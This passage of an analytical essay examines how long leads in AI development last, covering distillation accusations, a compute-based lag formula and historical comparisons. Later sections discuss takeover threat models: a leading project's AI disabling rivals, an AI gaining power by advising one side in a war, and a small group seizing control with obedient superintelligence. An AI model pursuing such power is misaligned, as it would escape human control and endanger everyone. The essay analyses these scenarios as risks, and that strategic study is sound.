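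A follower can get close to a leader's result with only an outline of the method. In 2020, DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs, but gave only an outline of how it worked. About seven months later, a small academic team published its own version, RoseTTAFold, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold scored 80 on a standard accuracy measure, against 90 for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much computing to train.

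Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic took much less time to reproduce the technique than to turn it into a product.

Knowing what works may help an AI developer more than it helped the Soviet Union, which still had to build the factories even with a stolen bomb design. AI companies use most of their research computing on experiments, not final training runs, so a competitor that learns which experiments succeeded can skip some of that work.

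Still, Epoch AI doubts that leaks could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a company that learned a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to work out much for themselves.

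Leaks also help leaders, who can read their rivals' papers and hire their staff, and who usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

### Products that rivals can question

Hiroshima proved to Stalin that an atomic bomb would work, but the explosion revealed little about how to build one. A language model sold to the public gives rivals the same kind of proof, and they can also ask it millions of questions.

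They can then use the answers for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the strict version, the student learns the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next piece of text. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they collect many answers and train the student to write similar ones. They can also use the teacher to grade the student's own answers, with the grades serving as rewards in reinforcement learning.

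In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

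OpenAI had made a similar accusation 11 days earlier in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It complained of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American companies (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs and had disguised where their requests came from. The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In written testimony to Congress, the policy researcher Yusuf Mahmood says that Google and xAI have made similar accusations.

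The accusers have commercial and political interests in the matter. Anthropic supports export controls, and it argues that people who credit Chinese progress to ingenuity wrongly conclude that the controls don't work. Its claims about the traffic are specific, but they are evidence only that the companies collected Claude's answers, not of how much doing so improved their models.

The chipmaker Nvidia, representing different interests, responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft, Meta and many smaller companies also signed. The letter calls distillation a widely used technique and urges lawmakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. It accepts that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern and doesn't dispute Anthropic's account of what happened.

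### How much distillation helps

Distillation doesn't need much data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into several smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that these examples contained about four billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. It also estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 billion tokens. Claude's answers therefore probably explain little of DeepSeek's progress, although OpenAI's accusation concerns a separate source of data.

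Student models distilled from R1 kept much of its ability if they were large enough. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. On one set of mathematics problems, distillation matched the score of ordinary training with less than a hundredth of the computation. On a set of difficult science questions, it reduced the computation only several-fold.

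Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power "several times" smaller across a broad range of abilities, but doesn't close it. Lambert thinks distillation probably explains a large part of how open-weight developers keep up, though he thinks it matters less than it used to because models now learn more from their own attempts at a task and less from another model's answers. The blogger scaling01 is sure only that distillation contributes something.

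Distillation may improve test scores more than it improves the model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memo that distilled models could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports. In early 2026, open-weight models were further behind on private tests than on public ones, which fits his warning. But the same gap would appear without any distillation if developers had trained their models on public test questions.

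An article on Just Security concludes from the disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That is probably true, but distillation does not explain well why the leading American companies are so close to one another. A model distilled from another can approach the original's level but needs something more to overtake it, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another.

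### Progress in small steps

A government's spending on an atomic bomb produces no weapon until the bomb is finished, but an AI company can sell a model slightly worse than the leader's, and the income helps pay for the next one. This makes it easier for followers to stay in the AI race.

Small steps also make it less risky to start early. AI developers can use small models to predict how much better a larger one will be, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they can commit themselves before a competitor finishes. Stalin waited to commit himself to the bomb until the United States had built one.

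Leads have lasted longer after large steps, as we would expect if small steps keep leads short. GPT-4 and o1 were large steps, and each held the top score for longer than the typical leader since. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with a new method, then the others work out what it did and copy it.

More frequent releases also make the lags look shorter. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 213 days on average in the first period they studied and every 51 days in the most recent one. If a follower improves steadily in private but releases a model only every 213 days, it will on average match the leader's old score about 107 days before it releases a model that shows this. With a release every 51 days, that wait falls to about 26 days. The public lag would shrink by 81 days even though the follower was no closer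 to the leader.

### A formula for the lag

Rapid growth in computing power can keep the lag short even when the follower has far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual measure, effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data. If a better method gives the same result with a third of the computing, adopting it has the same effect as tripling a developer's hardware.

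Suppose that effective compute grows G-fold a year for both companies, and that the follower always has 1/r of the leader's. After L years, the follower has G<sup>L</sup>/r times as much as the leader had at the start. It reaches the leader's starting level when G<sup>L</sup> equals r, so the lag in years is

L = ln r ÷ ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, if the follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power and effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the lag is 1.386 ÷ 2.485 = 0.56 years, or about 6.7 months.

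The amount of computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Growth in efficiency is much less certain. An Epoch AI essay on software progress gives a rough guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. An older estimate is threefold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about threefold, but for the cost of running models, not training them. Multiplying the growth in efficiency by the fivefold growth in computing gives a G of 15 with the threefold estimate and 50 with the tenfold one.

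The table applies both values to Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity each company used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the most, equivalent to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips.

| Follower | OpenAI's capacity ÷ follower's (r) | Predicted lag if G = 15 | Predicted lag if G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.10 | 0.4 months | 0.3 months |
| Anthropic | 1.46 | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |
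| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.75 | 2.5 months | 1.7 months |
| SpaceXAI | 2.83 | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |
| A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's capacity | 10 | 10.2 months | 7.1 months |

The figure in the last row is close to the average of seven months by which Chinese developers have trailed. But this is a weak test, because the full range of efficiency estimates gives anything from five to 12 months.

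The formula works less well for the American companies. It implies that the company with the most computing power always leads, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI in June 2026 after starting the year with about two thirds as much as OpenAI. That shouldn't happen if capability depends only on effective compute and both companies use their chips equally well.

The value of r also changes over time. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling. If capacity grew in line with spending, Anthropic would close its late-2025 gap with OpenAI in about 16 months.

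The assumption of equal efficiency probably makes followers with few chips look stronger than they are. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested some of the innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that save more computing as training runs grow. In their experiments, replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 in a small training run and 26 in one 30 times larger. A follower with fewer chips may therefore gain less from the same idea.

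Other evidence suggests that followers catch up more easily than the formula predicts. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model falls. If it falls 60-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in under seven months without adding chips. But the estimate relies on trend lines drawn through small numbers of models, a method that has sometimes produced absurd results.

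If distillation cuts the computing a follower needs to a third, the formula gives a lag roughly 3.4 months shorter when G is 50 and 4.9 months shorter when G is 15. The true benefit could be smaller, because some estimates of efficiency growth already include gains from distillation.

### The number of rivals

AI has more serious competitors than the superpower races had. Having more competitors should shorten the lead, as Bostrom argues in a note to his list of races, and a short calculation shows by how much.

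If finishing times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of s months, the expected gap between the first and second project is 1.13s months for two projects, 0.67s for five and 0.54s for ten. Going from two projects to ten therefore shortens the expected lead about as much as halving the spread in finishing times.

With two projects and a standard deviation of 24 months, the expected lead is 27 months, close to the average of just under 26 in Bostrom's list. With five projects and a standard deviation of four months, it is 2.7 months, close to recent leads in AI. Most of this tenfold drop comes from the smaller standard deviation. Five projects with a standard deviation of 24 months would still have an expected lead of 16 months, while two projects with a standard deviation of four months would have one of 4.5 months.

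These standard deviations are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the true ones. The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. Extra rivals would matter much more if every project had the same chance of success each month, however long it had already been working. The expected gap with five projects would then be a quarter of the gap with two.

A single spread in completion times doesn't fit Bostrom's list well either. If two projects' completion times each had a standard deviation of 24 months, the lead would be four months or less only about 9% of the time, but it was that short in three of his six races. The list fits better with a small spread for races in which both countries had parallel rocket programmes and a large one for races in which the Soviet Union started late.

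AI companies resemble the parallel rocket programmes. They use similar chips, read the same papers and started at roughly the same time. Only differences between the companies widen the gap between first and second, so a delay in Nvidia's next chip would add little to it, because it would hold up several of them at once.

### Ordinary products as a reference class

Bostrom could have used civilian industry as his reference class instead, and data on it already existed. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms. Competitors usually learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally reached them within about a year. The information spread through suppliers, customers, conferences, employees who changed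 jobs and competitors who took products apart, much as it now does in AI.

Mansfield's figures fit the early AI lags well. Competitors publicly matched GPT-3 after 18 months and GPT-4 after 12. But the typical lag of two or three months in 2025 and 2026 is too short for a rival to learn a secret at the pace Mansfield found and then use it to build a model. The rivals must either have learned much faster or already have been working on similar models.

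In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887–1986* (2001), Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort studied 46 product innovations and found that the time before competitors entered the market fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

On its own, the latest market-entry delay, about 41 months, would have been a worse guide to AI than the bombs and rockets in Bostrom's list, where the average lag was just under 26 months. The trend is more useful. The delay halved roughly every 23 years, which would imply about ten months for a product introduced in 2023, close to the 12 months it took to match GPT-4. But extending a trend by nearly 40 years is risky, and a company can enter a market without a product as good as the leader's. In 2014, this reference class would have given good reason to expect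 shorter leads, but not to predict a lag of seven weeks.

### A long lead in chipmaking equipment

Companies can still keep very long leads, including in the industry that supplies AI developers with chips. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that print the finest details of advanced chips with extreme-ultraviolet light. The machines produce this light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. They use extremely smooth mirrors to direct it onto the chip because glass lenses would absorb it.

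ASML delivered its first research machines in 2006 and its first pre-production model in 2010. Chipmakers were using the technology for mass production by 2019. No other company sold such a machine at the end of 2025, so ASML's lead was at least 19, 15 or six years, depending on the milestone. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, once leaders in lithography, both gave up trying to build one.

ASML's customers know that its machines work, and some could afford to take one apart. But they can't learn how to build one just by using it, because much of the knowledge is held by engineers at ASML and its specialised suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. A second manufacturer would also have to spend billions to compete for a handful of customers.

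Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team with former ASML engineers had built a prototype machine in Shenzhen that could produce extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Hiring people from ASML, the leader, evidently helped, but it didn't give the team ASML's supply chain.

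A company can sell a product, prove that it works, and still keep a long lead. How quickly competitors catch up also depends on whether they can obtain the inputs and learn from the product how to make their own. AI developers can do both much more easily than a company trying to compete with ASML.

### Causes that can and can't be told apart

Comparing American and Chinese developers is useful because some of the proposed causes would lead to opposite results. If distillation were the main reason followers keep up, the Chinese companies accused of doing it on a large scale should be at least as close to the leader as its American rivals are. But these companies are usually further behind and have much less computing power, so access to chips is probably more important than distillation.

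Anthropic and OpenAI published mathematical results almost simultaneously in autumn 2026, and Anthropic credited one of its results to an internal model. A competitor can't distil a model it can't use, so the two companies seem able to stay close without copying each other's products. Some ideas may still have passed between them through staff or papers.

The effect of distillation is much harder to separate from the effect of knowing that something is possible, because a new product shows rivals that it can be done and gives them outputs to copy on the same day. DeepSeek could have learned from o1's release that reinforcement learning was worth trying, learned from o1's answers what a good solution looks like, or both. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company discovered an idea independently or heard about it from a new employee.

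Smaller jumps between models and more rivals should both shorten leads, but their effects are also hard to separate because the two changes happened together. GPT-4 was a large jump, and it came out when few companies could afford to train anything similar. By 2025, the jumps were smaller and there were more serious competitors. There are too few cases to say how much each change contributed.

### What could lengthen leads again

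Tighter export controls would increase the leader's advantage in computing power, but by the formula above, each doubling of that advantage (r) adds only about two to three months to the lead. At the growth rates in the table, the leader would need thousands of times as much computing power as its nearest rival to have a three-year lead. Export controls alone are therefore unlikely to bring back leads as long as those in the bomb races.

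Chip export controls could still widen the gap with China. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much before about 2028 or 2029, because China's chip industry needs time to catch up. It quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, who said the gap might actually be widening. Chinese companies can reduce the controls' effect by smuggling chips or renting computing capacity abroad. The longer-term effect depends on whether China can make chips that compete with those made with ASML's machines.

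Keeping the best models off the market would prevent rivals from distilling them. If distillation saves Chinese developers three to five months, losing it would lengthen their average lag from seven months to between ten and twelve months. An American rival that does not distill would be less affected. The leader would also give up the income from selling its best model, which helps pay for its chips.

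Greater secrecy could delay rivals even more if it hid the existence of a new method. GCHQ stayed ahead for years partly because academics didn't know there was anything to find. But AI companies employ thousands of people who have friends and former colleagues at rival firms, and their customers would notice a large improvement.

A general slowdown would lengthen the leader's lead, because the same advantage in chips takes longer to make up when effective compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI warns that the top developers may soon be using so much of the world's computing power that they can't expand much faster than chipmakers can supply them. Total computing capacity sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate rather than fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would be nine to 14 months behind, up from seven to ten. Leads of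 more than three years would become likely only if growth in effective compute slowed to about twofold a year.

All these calculations assume that the leader and the follower improve at the same rate. That may stop being true once AI does much of the research. The company with the most chips could run more copies of a better model on its own research, so its effective compute might grow faster than its rival's. Epoch AI thinks the benefit so far is at most noticeable, but expects it to become much larger within a few years. The gap could then widen even if the leader's advantage in chips stayed the same.

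## Whether a lead of months could still be decisive

The leads measured in 2025 and 2026 are short compared with the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb. That alone doesn't refute the early writers, who cared about how much a leader could achieve before its rival caught up. If AI makes research much faster, a leader could make years of progress in a few months.

The calendar lag is the time between the two projects. The progress lag is the amount of progress the leader makes in that time, measured in months or years at the old pace of research:

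progress lag = calendar lag × speed-up

If research runs ten times as fast, a four-month lag equals 40 months of progress at the normal pace. That is close to the 49 months by which the Soviet Union trailed the United States in the atomic race.

Shulman and Armstrong relied on this distinction in their 2011 warning about rivals left many generations behind. They did not think better AI weapons alone would upset the balance between major powers, because a state with slightly worse drones could still use its older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack.

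### Bostrom's six-month example

Bostrom imagines a project that begins its takeoff six months before its nearest rival. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover, when the AI takes over most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence.

| | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Enters takeoff | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Reaches the crossover | Month 9 | Month 15 |
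| Reaches strong superintelligence | Month 12 | Month 18 |

The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader could use that time to disable its competitors and make its control permanent, so a rival could lose even if it began its takeoff before the leader finished.

The nine months before the crossover don't affect this result, since both projects need them. The leader finishes before the rival reaches the crossover whenever the lag is longer than the last stage, which takes three months in this example. Some recent leads are longer than that and some are shorter. A rival 100 days behind would reach the crossover about nine days after the leader finished, while one 52 days behind would reach it more than a month before. A Chinese developer seven months behind would reach it four months after the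 leader finished.

These durations are illustrative, and the example assumes that the lag stays at six months. Grace pointed out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. The rival might therefore make up some of the six months before the leader's AI takes over its own development.

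### Converting months into years

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, asked how far ahead a project would have to be to dominate the world. He was responding to people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many competitors keeping one another in check. He accepted their forecast but still put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

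He argues from military history that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead would be enough with technology advancing ten times as fast, and a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, would be enough at 100 times the speed.

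The table applies his conversion to recent lags in AI.

| Calendar lag | Progress lag at 10 times the speed | Progress lag at 100 times the speed | Speed-up needed for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 days | 1.4 years | 14 years | 211-fold |
| 100 days | 2.7 years | 27 years | 110-fold |
| 4 months | 3.3 years | 33 years | 90-fold |
| 7 months | 5.8 years | 58 years | 51-fold |

At ten times the speed, none of these lags comes close to 30 years. Kokotajlo also writes that a six-month lead could be like one of 15 to 150 years, but that would require research to run 30 to 300 times as fast. Speed-ups of 10 to 100 times would make it like a lead of only 5 to 50 years.

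The 30-year threshold is a guess. Nuclear weapons make it less convincing, because a country that is decades behind can still be too dangerous to attack. North Korea tested its first bomb 61 years after the United States did, and no one has disarmed it.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he put at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thought a lead of one to three years could be equally decisive. He added that a few months might be enough in a very rapid takeoff.

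Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the 20 to 30 years of military technology that separated the US-led coalition from Iraq in the Gulf War. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as before, an equivalent lead would be two to three years, which is much longer than any recent lead in AI. For the seven-month American lead over China to be worth as much, military technology would have to advance 34 to 51 times as fast as before. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles and enormous numbers of interceptors.

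### When the rival speeds up too

All these conversions assume that the leader benefits from faster research before its rival does. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its AI makes its research ten times as fast. If the rival has to build an equally good AI itself, it gets the same speed-up four months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace, while the rival has made four months' worth. The lead has grown from four months of progress to 40, and it stays at 40 once both are moving at the same speed.

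Now suppose the leader sells its AI, and the rival starts using it to speed up its own research on the same day the leader does. The rival is still behind by four months of progress at the old pace, but it can now cover that distance in 12 days, so the AI has shortened the lag instead of making it more valuable.

Whether a short lead becomes decisive therefore depends heavily on who can use the best models for research. AI companies have mostly sold access to theirs. If they kept future models for internal use, the industry would move closer to the 40-month case.

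A leader that keeps its models to itself can still lose them to spies. Kokotajlo argues that leaks won't become 10 to 100 times as frequent just because research becomes that much faster, since people and institutions will work much as they do now. That is plausible for ideas that spread through conversation, but a spy who copies a model's weights takes the results of years of work at once. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, a Chinese company trails by about six months in mid-2026 and by only two months after China steals an American model (recounted in a reply to Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*). The thief would still need chips to run the model, and with a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies.

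### Hanson's question about innovation

In his main objection to Bostrom in 2014, Hanson asked how a project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources could improve its software much faster than everyone else combined, when the rest of the world was already trying as hard as it could. The project could take over only if it improved that quickly.

He thinks of intelligence as skill at many different mental tasks. A machine would need thousands of good software modules to perform them, and no single insight would improve every module. He compares the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hopes to forge "industry" by himself. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Better software does help people write more software, but outsiders benefit from that too. A project could isolate itself to stop others copying its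 work, but it would then lose the income it needs to grow.

Modern AI has weakened part of this argument. Training one large model improves its mathematics, programming and translation together, so developers don't build a separate module for each. Hanson also wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice of a system's overall design make a huge difference. The transformer is a strong counterexample, because it cuts the computing needed for a large training run many times over. But his question about outsiders still applies, because several companies now have transformers, large training runs and AI that helps with research.

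Kokotajlo replies that a project can get ahead without producing more innovations than everyone else combined. In his model, each project can use all published innovations plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret innovations has the most available to it, even if it produces only a small share of the total.

The model does produce a lead, but it can be tiny. Suppose the world publishes 100 innovations a month, the leader makes 10 secret ones and its rival makes eight. After a year the leader has 1,320 and the rival 1,296. The rival gains 108 a month, so it is about a week behind. If the world publishes 20 a month while the leader makes 50 secret ones and the rival 40, the rival is two months behind after a year, although the leader makes less than half of all innovations. Hoarding gives a larger lead when a few secretive projects make most of the innovations. Kokotajlo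 adds that a project with more innovations should also innovate faster, which would widen the gap.

Christiano thought a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the world. Anthropic has recently been spending about $40 billion a year on computing. A team with that budget would need a 250-fold gain, ignoring growth in the world economy. That is still enormous, but ordinary spending has closed much of the gap between a small project and the rest of the world.

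### From research to weapons

An invention changes the military balance only once someone can use it. In Grace's reading group, Christiano argued that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He thought a government was more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to start taking the world's resources by force.

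MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the number of AI workers of a given capability that developers can run grows about 25-fold a year, because each one needs a tenth of the computing power it did the year before and the total supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold. The number of human researchers grows by less than 5% a year. So once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow very quickly.

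They don't expect every field to speed up equally. Mathematics and computer science could advance very fast, while drug development and particle physics would have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. Human decisions would be slower still. If history had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

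For any process that doesn't speed up, a lead is worth only its calendar length. If the Soviet Union had taken a tenth as long after the Trinity test to test its own bomb, while American factories worked at their actual pace, the American monopoly would have ended in December 1945, when the United States had two bombs in stock. Likewise, if an AI leader four months ahead designed a new drone, and its rival could build factories equally fast, the leader would have at most about four months' worth of drones when the rival's first ones came off the production line.

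A company can copy software in seconds, so hacking is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to have a military effect. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hackers might shut down an enemy's forces. But defenders could use AI to fix their systems first, and an attack on a nuclear power would have to disable nearly all of its weapons at once.

An AI might also gain power by using other people's armies. One member of Grace's group gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and many local allies explained much of their success. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have allies too, for example by advising one side in a war between humans. The AI wouldn't have to spend time building an army, but it would need allies willing to follow its advice, and their enemies might be getting advice from a rival AI.

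### A lead that lasts long enough for safety work

A leader could also use its lead to make its AI safe. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how much time there would be to prevent AI systems from pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and action by the US government one to three. A leading company acting alone would have its own lead of two to nine months. With even less support, a small team inside the company would have to do what it could with limited computing power.

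*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a company acting alone, which is to "burn the lead". The leading company, or several that agree to cooperate, would stop just before superintelligence and work on safety until a less careful competitor had almost caught up. Stopping that late would let them use the most capable AI for the research. If it made safety work ten times as fast, they could do 20 months of work at the old pace in two months.

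A leading company that pauses can't also use those months to keep its rival behind. In Bostrom's example, the leader could pause for up to three months and still finish before the rival's crossover. A six-month pause would let the rival finish at the same time.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, thinks a lead of months is far too short to reduce the risk from AI to a very low level. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he writes that this would take many years, even with help from AI, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Based on its modelling, the AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of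 AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Amodei has committed to trying a 14-day wait at Anthropic, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff.

A delay in the United States would probably shorten its lead by less than the length of the delay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal. They also suggest that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, but this would be risky if it applied only to American companies. If Chinese companies were seven months behind, they could start using a model of a given strength for research about two months before American companies were allowed to.

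Shorter pauses are easier to defend. Abu Baker argues in a post that American companies could stop for a month without losing their lead over China. A reply to the post gives the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 162 on Epoch AI's index, a score that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded six months earlier. A month is a sixth of that lead, but more than half of the lead on the scale that put Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days behind.

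Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls, and that a lead that large by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". The lower figure is plausible, because ending distillation alone might lengthen China's average lag to 10–12 months. But by the formula for the lag in computing power, lengthening the lag from seven months to 24 would require the American advantage in chips to grow roughly 50- to 250-fold, unless AI had already begun to speed up the leader's research more than its rivals'.

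A company might be able to do some safety work without using up any of its lead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and making its AI more capable. Moving computing power from customers to safety research doesn't delay any new capability. In the model, doing this early reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it would be 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it would be 25%. These numbers depend on assumptions about how much safety research helps. Serving fewer customers would also reduce income, so the company could still lose ground to a rival that didn't do the same.

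In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed giving up the lead altogether. In its scenario *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, which allows dozens of others to catch up. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights".

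The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of an unrestricted race to have much of a lead or to slow down unilaterally. It also warns that a tiny group could control the world's only superintelligences "for some months" and might use them to take over. Both could be true because a few months could be too short to make an AI safe but long enough to seize power using an obedient one.

An agreement to slow down would also change how long it would take a cheater to get ahead. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. A secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander also warns that economic growth could create an imbalance without any secret project. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold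 advantage in ten years. The plan therefore calls for both countries to monitor and limit AI-driven growth as well as AI research.
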